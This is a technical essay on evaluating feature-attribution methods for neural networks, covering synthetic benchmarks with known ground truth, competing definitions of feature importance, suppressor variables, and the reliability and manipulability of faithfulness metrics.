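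The correct map changes with the question even when the image stays the same, so a method that always highlights every object does badly, although it might do well on photographs with a single object. The images are unmodified and come from the same distribution as the training data, so the test avoids the main weakness of feature removal. Arras and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on one network, and some of their conclusions contradict earlier comparisons.

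A more recent dataset, from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), has busier backgrounds. It places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so networks cannot use the backgrounds to tell the classes apart. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse methods such as those in the Grad-CAM family.

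Both datasets mark which pixels should matter, but not how much each one matters to the network.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure how much each part of an object affects a model's output by removing that part. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These make 2,592 possible birds, and they drew 50 at random to serve as classes. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

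Because software draws the birds, it can leave out a beak and show the background in its place. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from birds in half of the training images. They treated all classes that fitted the remaining parts as equally likely to be correct. An image of a bird without a beak therefore resembles images the network was trained on, unlike a photograph with a grey patch.

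The true importance of a part is the drop in the score for the bird's class when that part disappears. An attribution's correctness score is the rank correlation ρ between its scores for the five parts and these drops, rescaled to (1 + ρ)/2. If a method swaps two neighbouring parts in the order, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A score of 0.5 means no correlation. The table gives the results for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer:

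| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

(RISE hides random areas of the image many times and gives high scores to areas that were visible when the output was high.)

The best of these scores, 0.79, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.58. The methods were better at finding which parts mattered than at ranking them. When Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, the networks still chose the same class for 86% to 94% of the birds. The measure may account for part of this gap, because if several parts matter almost equally, tiny differences decide their true order.

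The published averages can also mislead. LIME's overall score is about 0.3, far below most of the others, because the benchmark treats its maps as yes-or-no masks. Correctness is undefined for such masks, and the average counts it as zero.

Like the removal tests, this definition of importance favours methods that use the same operation. It also misses redundant features. If either the beak or the tail alone were enough to identify a bird, both would count as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because most attribution methods also give each feature a separate score.

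### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to three new types of data. The true importance of part j is again

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Since gⱼ comes from the model's own output, it describes what the model does even when the model is often wrong. The constructions that infer the answer from high accuracy don't have this advantage.

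For images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable classes. For time series, they recorded the distance from the centre to each point, in order around the silhouette's outline, so removing a wing from the picture changes a stretch of the series. Their tables have three columns of values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and they define removing a feature as lowering its value by one step.

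They tested nine methods, though not every method on every type of data. These are the average similarities to the ground truth, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
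| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (two variants) | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

(DeepLIFT passes the difference from a baseline back through the network. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP's averages by fitting a linear model, T-SHAP adapts SHAP to time series, and LORE derives its explanations from simple rules.)

On silhouettes, all the methods scored between 0.29 and 0.38. The standard deviation for Integrated Gradients was 0.43, larger than its average, so the small differences among the top methods mean little. A second measure, of how well a map separates the important area from randomly chosen pixels, reversed the order. A random map scores 0.5 on this measure. LIME, the worst method by similarity, scored 0.93, while the plain gradient scored 0.50. LIME first divides the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background but doesn't show which part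 of the bird mattered.

KernelSHAP's result on time series is close to zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest this is because KernelSHAP treats each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. They also simplified its baseline data to save computation, so the result may not hold for KernelSHAP in general.

The plain gradient's near-perfect result on tables follows largely from how the ground truth is defined. The derivative of f with respect to xⱼ is the limit of

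(f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by h)) / h

as h shrinks to zero. The ground truth is the top of this fraction with h = 0.01. Dividing every feature's value by the same h makes no difference, because the similarity measure rescales both maps anyway. The test therefore compares the gradient with something very close to itself.

Integrated Gradients measures how much a feature contributed relative to a baseline of zero, which can be very different. The labels in the tables depend on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

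0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

Suppose a model outputs the sum itself and the input is (1, 0.5, 0.5). The first sine has levelled off at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step barely changes the output, and x₁ gets about 1% of the true importance. But raising x₁ from 0 to 1 contributes 0.5 of the total output of 0.77, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 65%. Both answers are correct, but the similarity between them is only 0.36.

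Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the higher scores on tabular data to the simpler setting, and they see an advantage in a one-step change needing no external baseline. However, choosing a small step also determines what is measured. The result supports using the plain gradient to estimate how a slight change in a feature would affect the output, but it does not show that Integrated Gradients is worse at dividing the output among the features.

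Another benchmark for tabular data, from *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), has a similar bias. Its synthetic data have 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. For the nonlinear tasks, the ground truth is gradient × input, computed on the formula that generated the data. In one task, the score for a class is x₀x₁ + x₂. At x₀ = 1.2 and x₁ = x₂ = 1, gradient × input gives 1.2, 1.2 and 1, so x₂ matters least. SHAP with a baseline of zero gives 0.6, 0.6 and 1, so x₂ matters most, and the benchmark would mark down even exactly computed SHAP values.

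Katakam's own method, a filtered version of gradient × input, had the best rank correlation on all three tasks. On the task with products, it scored 0.53 against 0.47 for SHAP. The share of attribution given to the irrelevant features is a more neutral measure, since both definitions give them zero. Katakam's method also did best on this measure, giving them 40% against 50% for SHAP. But the ground truth describes the formula rather than the trained network, which may have learned to use some of the irrelevant features.

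### Networks with weights set by hand

Even perfect accuracy on synthetic data doesn't prove that a network uses every intended feature. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. It reached 100% accuracy using only the edge objects, so the researchers set the weights by hand instead.

Their main network finds the most common of several known colours in an image. It builds a colour detector from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. To recognise the whole number N, it uses

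I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

which is 0 up to i and 1 from i + 1 onwards. The difference between this function for i = N − 1 and for i = N is 1 when x = N and 0 for every other whole number. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise a colour. Later layers count the matching pixels and turn the counts into probabilities. Every pixel of a known colour matters equally, counting for its own colour and against the others, and the background does not matter.

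Zhang and colleagues score a map by precision and recall. Precision is the same as relevance mass, and recall is the average score of the true pixels after dividing the map by its highest score. In the nine-pixel example, precision is 0.72 and recall is (1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.45. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.72 × 0.45 / (0.72 + 0.45) = 0.55. A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5.

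The results depended heavily on settings. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the dark grey of the background, because the method gives zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline. LIME passed or failed depending on which algorithm divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored signs and failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately.

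They treat a fail as evidence that a method can't be relied on for every network of this kind, but they don't treat a pass as proof that it can. Even a fail needs some caution, because the network is unusual. Between whole numbers, the detector's output rises in a straight line to 1 at N and then falls, so every pixel that matters sits exactly on a sharp peak, where the gradient has no single value. A trained network would rarely put all its important pixels at such points.

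*XAI-Units* builds small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, like unit tests in software. One tests features that cancel each other out, as when a drug that lowers fever makes a normal temperature uninformative. For example, ReLU(x − 10c) is 2 when x = 2 and c = 0, but 0 when c = 1. The gradient is zero for both features all along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to x = 2 and c = 1, so Integrated Gradients gives both a score of 0. SHAP averages each feature's effect with and without the other, which gives 1 for x and −1 for c and so shows the conflict.

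In the benchmark's own test of such conflicts, on a hand-set network, Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175, and the sampled estimate of SHAP's averages had 0.055. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same averages with a linear model, had the largest error, 0.470. The hand-set network exaggerated the weakness of Integrated Gradients. On networks trained to do the same task, the method's error fell to 0.060, possibly because those networks spread the cancellation over many units.

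Hand-set networks can also expose errors that are hard to notice on trained ones. In another test, some features have no effect on the model's probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the Captum library, had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-set networks. *XAI-Units* traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities, although DeepLIFT's designers had recommended applying it to the raw scores. Following that recommendation reduced the error to zero. On the trained networks, the uncorrected code had an error of only 0.002, too small to suggest a bug.

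## Checking that the ground truth is true and carries over

If a researcher sets a network's weights by hand, she knows which features it uses. Most benchmark designers train the network instead, and assume that it learned to use the features that determine the label. This assumption equates two notions that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate in their work on silhouettes and tables. The data ground truth is the set of features responsible for the label. The model ground truth is the set of features that influence the trained model's output, even if the model relies on the wrong ones. An attribution explains a model, so evaluating its correctness requires the model ground truth.

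High accuracy doesn't prove that the two match, because equally accurate models can use different information. Zhang and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, after a 2001 paper by Breiman. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and their order of importance is reversed between two equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the Lean language, that no ranking can be correct for both models, stay the same across models, and still put one feature ahead of the other. A single answer key for a dataset can therefore be wrong for some of the models trained on it.

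### Three checks on the answer key

An evaluator can check a key on the model whose attributions she wants to score:

1. Test the model on inputs that contain only the intended feature. High accuracy shows that the feature is enough.
2. Test it on inputs without the intended feature. Accuracy near chance shows that the rest of the input is not enough.
3. Change the intended feature while leaving the rest alone, then do the reverse, and record how the output moves each time.

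Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, relied on the first check. In their dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the animal. Their model was accurate on backgrounds alone, so they took the background to be the only correct thing to highlight, and they concluded that attribution methods can diagnose this kind of fault. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model on the same dataset and found that it did well on the background alone, on the foreground alone and on both together. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct. (BAM's object model doesn't have this problem, since its accuracy fell to about 10% without the object.)

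Passing the first two checks is still not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues' network with the ignored central object had only two training images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the edge, and the other showed a round object in each place. The network classified both correctly from the edge objects alone, but got only one of two right from the central objects alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it ignored the centre completely, which may be true but doesn't follow. Let e and c stand for the edge and central objects, with 1 for round, −1 for rectangular and 0 for missing, and suppose a network answers "round" whenever this score is positive:

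2e + c + 1.5

With the edge object alone, the score is 3.5 for round and −0.5 for rectangular, so both answers are right. With the central object alone, the scores are 2.5 and 0.5, so the network answers "round" both times and is right once. These accuracies match those Zhang and colleagues observed. Only the third check reveals that the central object can still change the answer in the full image. Replacing the central rectangle with a round object raises the score from −1.5 to 0.5, which changes the answer from "rectangular" to "round".

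The third check can also detect effects too small to change the model's answer. BAM's scene model was about as accurate with pasted objects as without them, but Yang and Kim report that removing the object made the model more confident on most of the images it had classified correctly. The object made some difference, although part of the increase may have come from uncovering the scenery behind it.

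Interventions can also miss features that the model uses. Changing one of two redundant features may do nothing, so an evaluator should also change them together. Randomising the labels, as Zhou and colleagues did with their bird images, removes the need for altered test images. With random labels, a model needs the planted feature to be accurate, but other features may still affect its output slightly. Zhou and colleagues accept this effect for their models with 95% accuracy and consider it small.

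### A feature that helps without being informative

Even when everyone agrees on what the model computes, they may disagree about which features deserve credit. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a case with a label z and a disturbance d that has nothing to do with it. The model receives two features, x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which removes the disturbance and recovers z exactly. With two possible values for z and two for d, the cases are:

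| z | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If all four are equally likely, x₂ alone gives 50% accuracy, because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. x₁ alone gives 75%, because x₁ = 1 occurs with both labels. Together they give 100%. A feature like x₂, which improves predictions without being predictive on its own, is a suppressor variable.

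Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider suppressors to be common in real data. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. The weather or the lighting in a photograph can play the same role.

The suppressor can even get the larger weight in absolute value. In another of their examples, x₁ and x₂ contain noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ contains the label. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight that is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. If c = 0.8 and s₁ is twice s₂, the weight of x₂ is −1.6 times that of x₁.

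Haufe and colleagues argue that a nonzero score should indicate a statistical association between the feature and the label. They list popular methods that lack this property, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. They also list pixel flipping, so a map would score better on a removal test for assigning importance to x₂.

They base their argument on what people do with the scores. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may reject a good model because age scores highly. An auditor may conclude that a model discriminates by sex when it is only removing sex-related variation from another measurement. A researcher may report a link with the disease that doesn't exist, and changing a suppressor can't treat the disease.

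x₂ must get credit by the standard of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, because changing it changes the output. In the last row of the table, setting x₂ to zero moves the output from 1 to 3. Haufe and colleagues can reply that this edit is artificial. They note, in a version of the example, that a real change in the disturbance would alter both features and leave the output unchanged. So the dispute is partly about whether to test a feature by changing a single entry in the table or by changing the process that produced the table.

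I think x₂ should be scored as important if the question is what the model used. If a hospital stopped recording age, its model would no longer work, and the hospital could not have foreseen this from an explanation that scored age at zero. But Haufe and colleagues are right that such a score doesn't show whether age is linked to the disease. Checking that requires looking at the data, which is easy for a single column.

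### Every answer key contains a definition of importance

The same model and the same input can have several answer keys. For the model x₁ − x₂ and the last row of the table, they are:

| Definition of importance | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the label | yes | no |
| Slope of the output | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution measured from zero | 3 | −2 |
| Contribution measured from the average input | 2 | −1 |
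| Accuracy the best model loses without the feature | 50 points | 25 points |

The plain gradient scores perfectly under the second definition, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero under the third, and SHAP under the fourth, but none of them does under the first. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used the first definition and found that many popular methods performed poorly. This is a good reason not to read the scores as associations, but it isn't evidence that the methods misdescribe the model.

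Koenen and Wright show how much a method's ranking can depend on the definition of ground truth. In one simulation, they correlated each method's scores with the features' actual contributions over 1,000 test cases, and the plain gradient did no better than guessing. In another, the methods only had to identify which ten of 20 features affected the outcome, and the gradient was almost perfect for linear effects. The gradient of a linear effect is constant, so it can show which features matter but can't track how their contributions vary from case to case. Methods based on Shapley values, the averaging behind SHAP, did well in both simulations, which is stronger support than doing well under one definition. However, the simulated features were uncorrelated, so none were suppressors.

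### What a user can conclude from a score

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can learn from an attribution score about how the output would change if one feature moved slightly, for example whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant.

Their main theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

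The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with many kinds of behaviour further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models aren't.

One feature is enough to see the difficulty. Let its value be 2 and its baseline 0, and let the output follow straight lines between the points shown:

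| Model | Output at 0, 1, 2 and 3 | If the feature rises from 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Output rises | 2 |
| B | 0, 3, 2, 1 | Output falls | 2 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2 | Output stays the same | 2 |
| D | 0, 1, 0, −1 | Output falls | 0 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. By linearity, the score stays the same if the model also adds functions of other features. Suppose a user who sees a score of 2 answers "falls" with probability h and "rises" otherwise. She is right about model B with probability h and about model A with probability 1 − h. These two probabilities add up to 1 for any h, as they would if she ignored the score and tossed a coin.

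Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. They cite a study of clinical trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

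The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and training might rarely produce a troublesome pair. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem also doesn't show that the scores are incorrect. A score of 2 is the correct difference from the baseline for A, B and C, but that difference isn't what the user asked about. The plain gradient distinguishes the three models, though it is reliable only for very small changes.

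An evaluator should choose the task first, then compare attributions with direct queries to the model. Model B outputs 2.1, 2 and 1.9 for inputs of 1.9, 2 and 2.1, so three runs show that its output falls as the input rises near 2. An attribution is worth using for this task only if it predicts such changes about as well as direct queries do, with no more computation. Close agreement with an answer key made of contributions wouldn't show that.

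### From controlled settings to natural data

Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method fails in a simple controlled environment, it can be unreliable in real use. A single failure refutes the claim that the method works for every network of a given kind, but it doesn't show that the method is wrong about another trained network. The failure predicts failure elsewhere only if its cause is also present there.

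Some causes of attribution error clearly carry over from test models to other networks. For example, Integrated Gradients gives no credit to pixels that match its baseline, whatever the network. Other causes are specific to the test setup, such as the hand-set weights in *XAI-Units* that exaggerated the same method's error on conflicting features.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same failures in VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and found similar patterns. DeepSHAP again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and LIME's maps changed with how the image was divided. This supports their argument, but they could only judge the maps by eye, because nobody knows which pixels VGG16 used. Their own network had 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and they tested no transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

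Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed 16 image benchmarks with artificial ground truth and found no consensus on the best attribution method. Some methods never came first in any study, which they take as a possible sign that those methods are unreliable. I put little weight on that, because 13 of the 32 methods appeared in only one study. The disagreement over the best method is also hard to interpret, since the studies used different models, scores and definitions of importance. Still, if easy tests predicted hard ones, these benchmarks should at least agree with each other, so the review gives no support for assuming that a ranking from one of them carries over to natural data.

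The review also shows that researchers rarely derive the key from the model's behaviour. Only FunnyBirds does so by intervening on the trained model. Twelve of the 16 keys mark each pixel only as important or not, and 11 of the benchmarks can't be adapted to a user's own data.

The other five come closer to natural conditions by using mosaics. An evaluator arranges photographs of different classes in a grid, usually two by two, computes the attribution for one class, and measures how much of it falls on that class's photographs. She can use her own images and doesn't have to retrain the model. But using this key means assuming that the model recognises each photograph and that the other photographs don't affect the chosen class's score. A picture of a cat may count as evidence against "dog", and a correct map would then include it. One of the five modifies the network to stop the other photographs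 from affecting the score, and so tests a slightly different model.

Evaluators running controlled tests also know which feature to look for, while users don't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) observes that explanations have often exposed misleading signals that people already suspected, but seem to work poorly for unexpected ones. A developer whose method finds a planted watermark has some reason to trust it with similar watermarks, but much less reason to think it would lead her to a fault that nobody had thought of.

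## Testing the scoring metrics themselves

When an attribution gets a poor score, the fault may lie in the attribution or in the metric. Evaluators therefore have to test the metrics too, which researchers call meta-evaluation.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky et al., 2025) reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed a new metric, or a variant of one, for evaluating explanations without human subjects. The review identified more than 400 metrics in 41 families, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note in their work on silhouettes. Metrics in the same family can measure different properties. For example, the review's online catalogue, hosted by the German AI research centre DFKI, lists more than 100 papers in the family that compares explanations with a dataset's answer key. Some take the key from synthetic data, which tests correctness, while others take it from human annotators, which tests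 plausibility.

A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that a valid metric must be reliable, but a reliable one need not be valid. Testing validity directly requires knowing the right explanation, so most tests look for signs of unreliability or obvious mistakes. An evaluator can:

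- give the metric maps that have nothing to do with the model, and check that it scores them badly;
- check whether it ranks attribution methods in the same order on different images and in repeated runs;
- change settings that have no agreed value, such as the replacement colour, and see whether the ranking changes;
- apply it to a model so simple that the right explanation is known.

### Maps that should score badly

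Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared 14 metrics on nine attribution methods and three dummy methods. The dummies were random noise, a Sobel edge filter and a fixed blob in the middle of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

A dummy can reasonably do well on some metrics. The blob did best on Max-Sensitivity, as expected, because it never changes. All three dummies should do badly on correctness, but none of the six correctness metrics ranked all three badly on every network and dataset. Pixel Flipping, which is the deletion test, and Selectivity, which deletes patches instead of pixels, both ranked random noise well on ResNet-50. Another metric ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

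The blob does well partly because photographers tend to put the object in the middle, but that doesn't explain why random noise succeeds on Pixel Flipping. Noise may do well because scattered black pixels disturb a network, since Stassin and colleagues observe that maps with scattered high scores usually do better than others. If so, Pixel Flipping has the opposite bias to ROAR, which favors smooth maps.

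Tomsett and colleagues found a similar failure when they deleted the lowest-scored pixels first, which should have little effect on the model's output if the map is good. An edge detector was one of the two best methods. It gives low scores to large patches of uniform colour, and replacing them with the average colour removes little information.

Results for text are more encouraging. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes diagnosticity, a test Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 to measure how well a metric separates real explanations from random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better on it than other metrics. However, a metric that can tell an attribution from noise may still be unable to tell a good attribution from a mediocre one.

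### Consistency across images and runs

Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether metrics rank methods consistently. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods and the edge detector on all 10,000 test images. Besides deletion in both orders, they used the Faithfulness Estimate, which removes one pixel at a time and correlates the drops in output with the pixels' scores. Each metric produces a ranking of the methods for each image, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well these rankings agree:

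α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between images, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from random rankings. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The highest alpha was 0.48, for deleting the 100 highest-scored pixels and filling them with the average colour. Rankings from different images therefore differed about half as much as random rankings would. Leaving out the edge detector, which this metric consistently ranked low, reduced alpha to 0.37, and also switching to random fill colours reduced it to 0.13. For the Faithfulness Estimate without the edge detector, alpha was below 0.1 with either fill.

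The metric may not cause all of this inconsistency, because an attribution method may really be better on some images and worse on others. Averages over 10,000 images were precise. But with an alpha this low, a method's good average doesn't reliably indicate whether its map of a particular image is right, which is what a doctor looking at one scan needs to know.

Another of their tests checks whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image. They treat a high correlation as a sign of reliability, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses the test. But a high correlation is hard to interpret, because a metric that ignored the attribution map and measured only how easily the network is disturbed on each image would get a correlation of 1.

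Metrics that involve random choices can also give different scores when repeated on the same image. Gevaert and colleagues computed Sensitivity-n 100 times on each of 256 images. This metric removes random sets of n pixels and correlates the drop in output with the removed pixels' total attribution. On datasets of large images, removing whole segments instead of single pixels made the repeated scores much more consistent.

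### Small and large disturbances

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) built MetaQuantus, a tool that tests a metric by changing either the image or the network's weights and recomputing the scores. A minor change, which leaves the predicted class the same, should not alter the metric's scores or its ranking of methods. A disruptive change, which alters the prediction, should make the scores worse. MetaQuantus grades each behaviour twice from 0 to 1, once from the distribution of the scores and once from their order, and averages the four grades.

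On ImageNet, Pixel Flipping's grades under changes to the weights were 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, an average of 0.774. Over both kinds of change, it averaged 0.698. Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random groups of pixels and compares the drop in the model's output with the pixels' total attribution scores, averaged 0.480. None of the ten metrics tested averaged 1.

However, a metric whose scores vary slightly at random can't be expected to exceed 0.875 out of 1. The first of its four grades is an average p-value from a statistical test of whether the scores changed, and p-values average 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance. With perfect marks on the other three grades, the overall score would average (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875.

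Faithfulness Correlation still performs badly. When Hedström and colleagues used it to rank three attribution methods on ImageNet, only 33% to 34% of the ranks stayed the same after a minor change, about the same as the one third that random shuffling would preserve on average. The metric's random choice of pixels may have caused much of this instability.

The disruptive changes are a more doubtful test of a correctness metric. An attribution can correctly explain a network with scrambled weights, so its score need not fall. A metric can also do well without being valid. One that ignored the attribution map and returned the model's probability for the original class would barely move after a minor change and would usually fall after a disruptive one, so its average would be close to the maximum. Hedström and colleagues accept that their framework tests reliability and cannot establish validity.

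### Models with a known explanation

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested validity more directly by using decision trees. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one pixel in this case, so the pixels on its path are the ones it used. The researchers weighted each pixel by how well its question had separated the training data. They trained one tree on images of simple shapes on a black background and another on shapes over photographed textures, using 50,000 images each time. They then scored the trees' own explanations on 2,000 further images of each kind:

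| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

They conclude that these metrics are not reliable enough for real use. But part of the gap comes from the expected scores. Region Perturbation deletes patches in order of importance and averages the drop in output. In the earlier example of f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the best order gives drops of 0, 3, 5 and 6. Their average is 3.5, or 58% of the output, so even a perfect explanation does not score 1.

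The two correlation metrics compare an explanation's weights with drops in the output. The trees' weights describe the training data, not the effect of each pixel on one image's output, so even a perfect metric might not give exactly 1. That mismatch doesn't readily explain why Faithfulness Correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 on textured backgrounds, since the researchers derived the explanations the same way both times. They attribute the fall to out-of-distribution inputs, because a blacked-out pixel blends into a black background but not into a texture.

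### How a free choice lets a method win

If a metric's settings affect the ranking, an evaluator can choose those that favour her own method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, did this deliberately with a deletion test. They varied the number of pixels removed per step (three options), what replaced the pixels (either of two kinds of noise, or blurring) and whether the scores were normalised. All 18 combinations use options that are common in the literature.

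They compared three attribution methods: the size of the gradient, KernelSHAP, and LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. On 500 small chest X-rays from the PneumoniaMNIST dataset, each method could be the winner (lower scores are better):

| Method | Initial settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour the gradient | Chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
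|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **21.31** | **43.53** | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Size of the gradient | 23.28 | 47.42 | **19.61** | 19.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | **19.55** |

KernelSHAP wins by only 2%, and choosing favourable settings does not always make a method win. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed ahead of the other two methods even under the settings chosen to favour them.

Stassin and colleagues found that some metrics depend much more than others on what replaces the removed features. They compared each metric's scores across four replacements using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. Selectivity stayed above 0.85, while Pixel Flipping sometimes fell below 0.2. But Selectivity gave random noise a good rank, so its consistency does not show that it is valid.

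An evaluator can also choose between metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) applied 20 metrics to 17 attribution methods and tested whether metrics for the same property agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For KernelSHAP on images, they passed this test in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, gradient × input and DeepLIFT, they passed in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Someone promoting one of these three methods would have a good chance of finding a metric that favours it.

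Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. In Klein and colleagues' study, three metrics of an explanation's complexity agreed almost perfectly, but all three rated Grad-CAM's compact maps as more complex than speckled ones. The metrics treat each pixel separately and don't account for whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging a method's rank over all reasonable settings. Klein and colleagues average the rank over many metrics and also report how much it varies. Both approaches make it harder to pick a favourable result, but an average gives every setting or metric the same weight, however good it is. If five of the metrics in a collection are biased towards scattered maps, the average will be too.

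### Which disagreements have an excuse

One reply is that metrics disagree because they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* applies this argument to metrics of correctness. The general idea of correctness leaves open which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results, so whoever designs a metric has to choose. The paper proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

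A small model shows how two metrics can disagree without either being wrong. Let f = 2·max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of 0, so the output is 3. One explanation selects only x₁ and another selects only x₃:

| Explanation | Output without the feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output with only the feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
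| {x₃} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Comprehensiveness favours x₃, because x₂ can replace x₁ but nothing can replace x₃. Sufficiency favours x₁, because x₁ alone preserves more of the output. Comprehensiveness is therefore the better metric for finding which features the model needs, and sufficiency for finding which features would be enough for the output.

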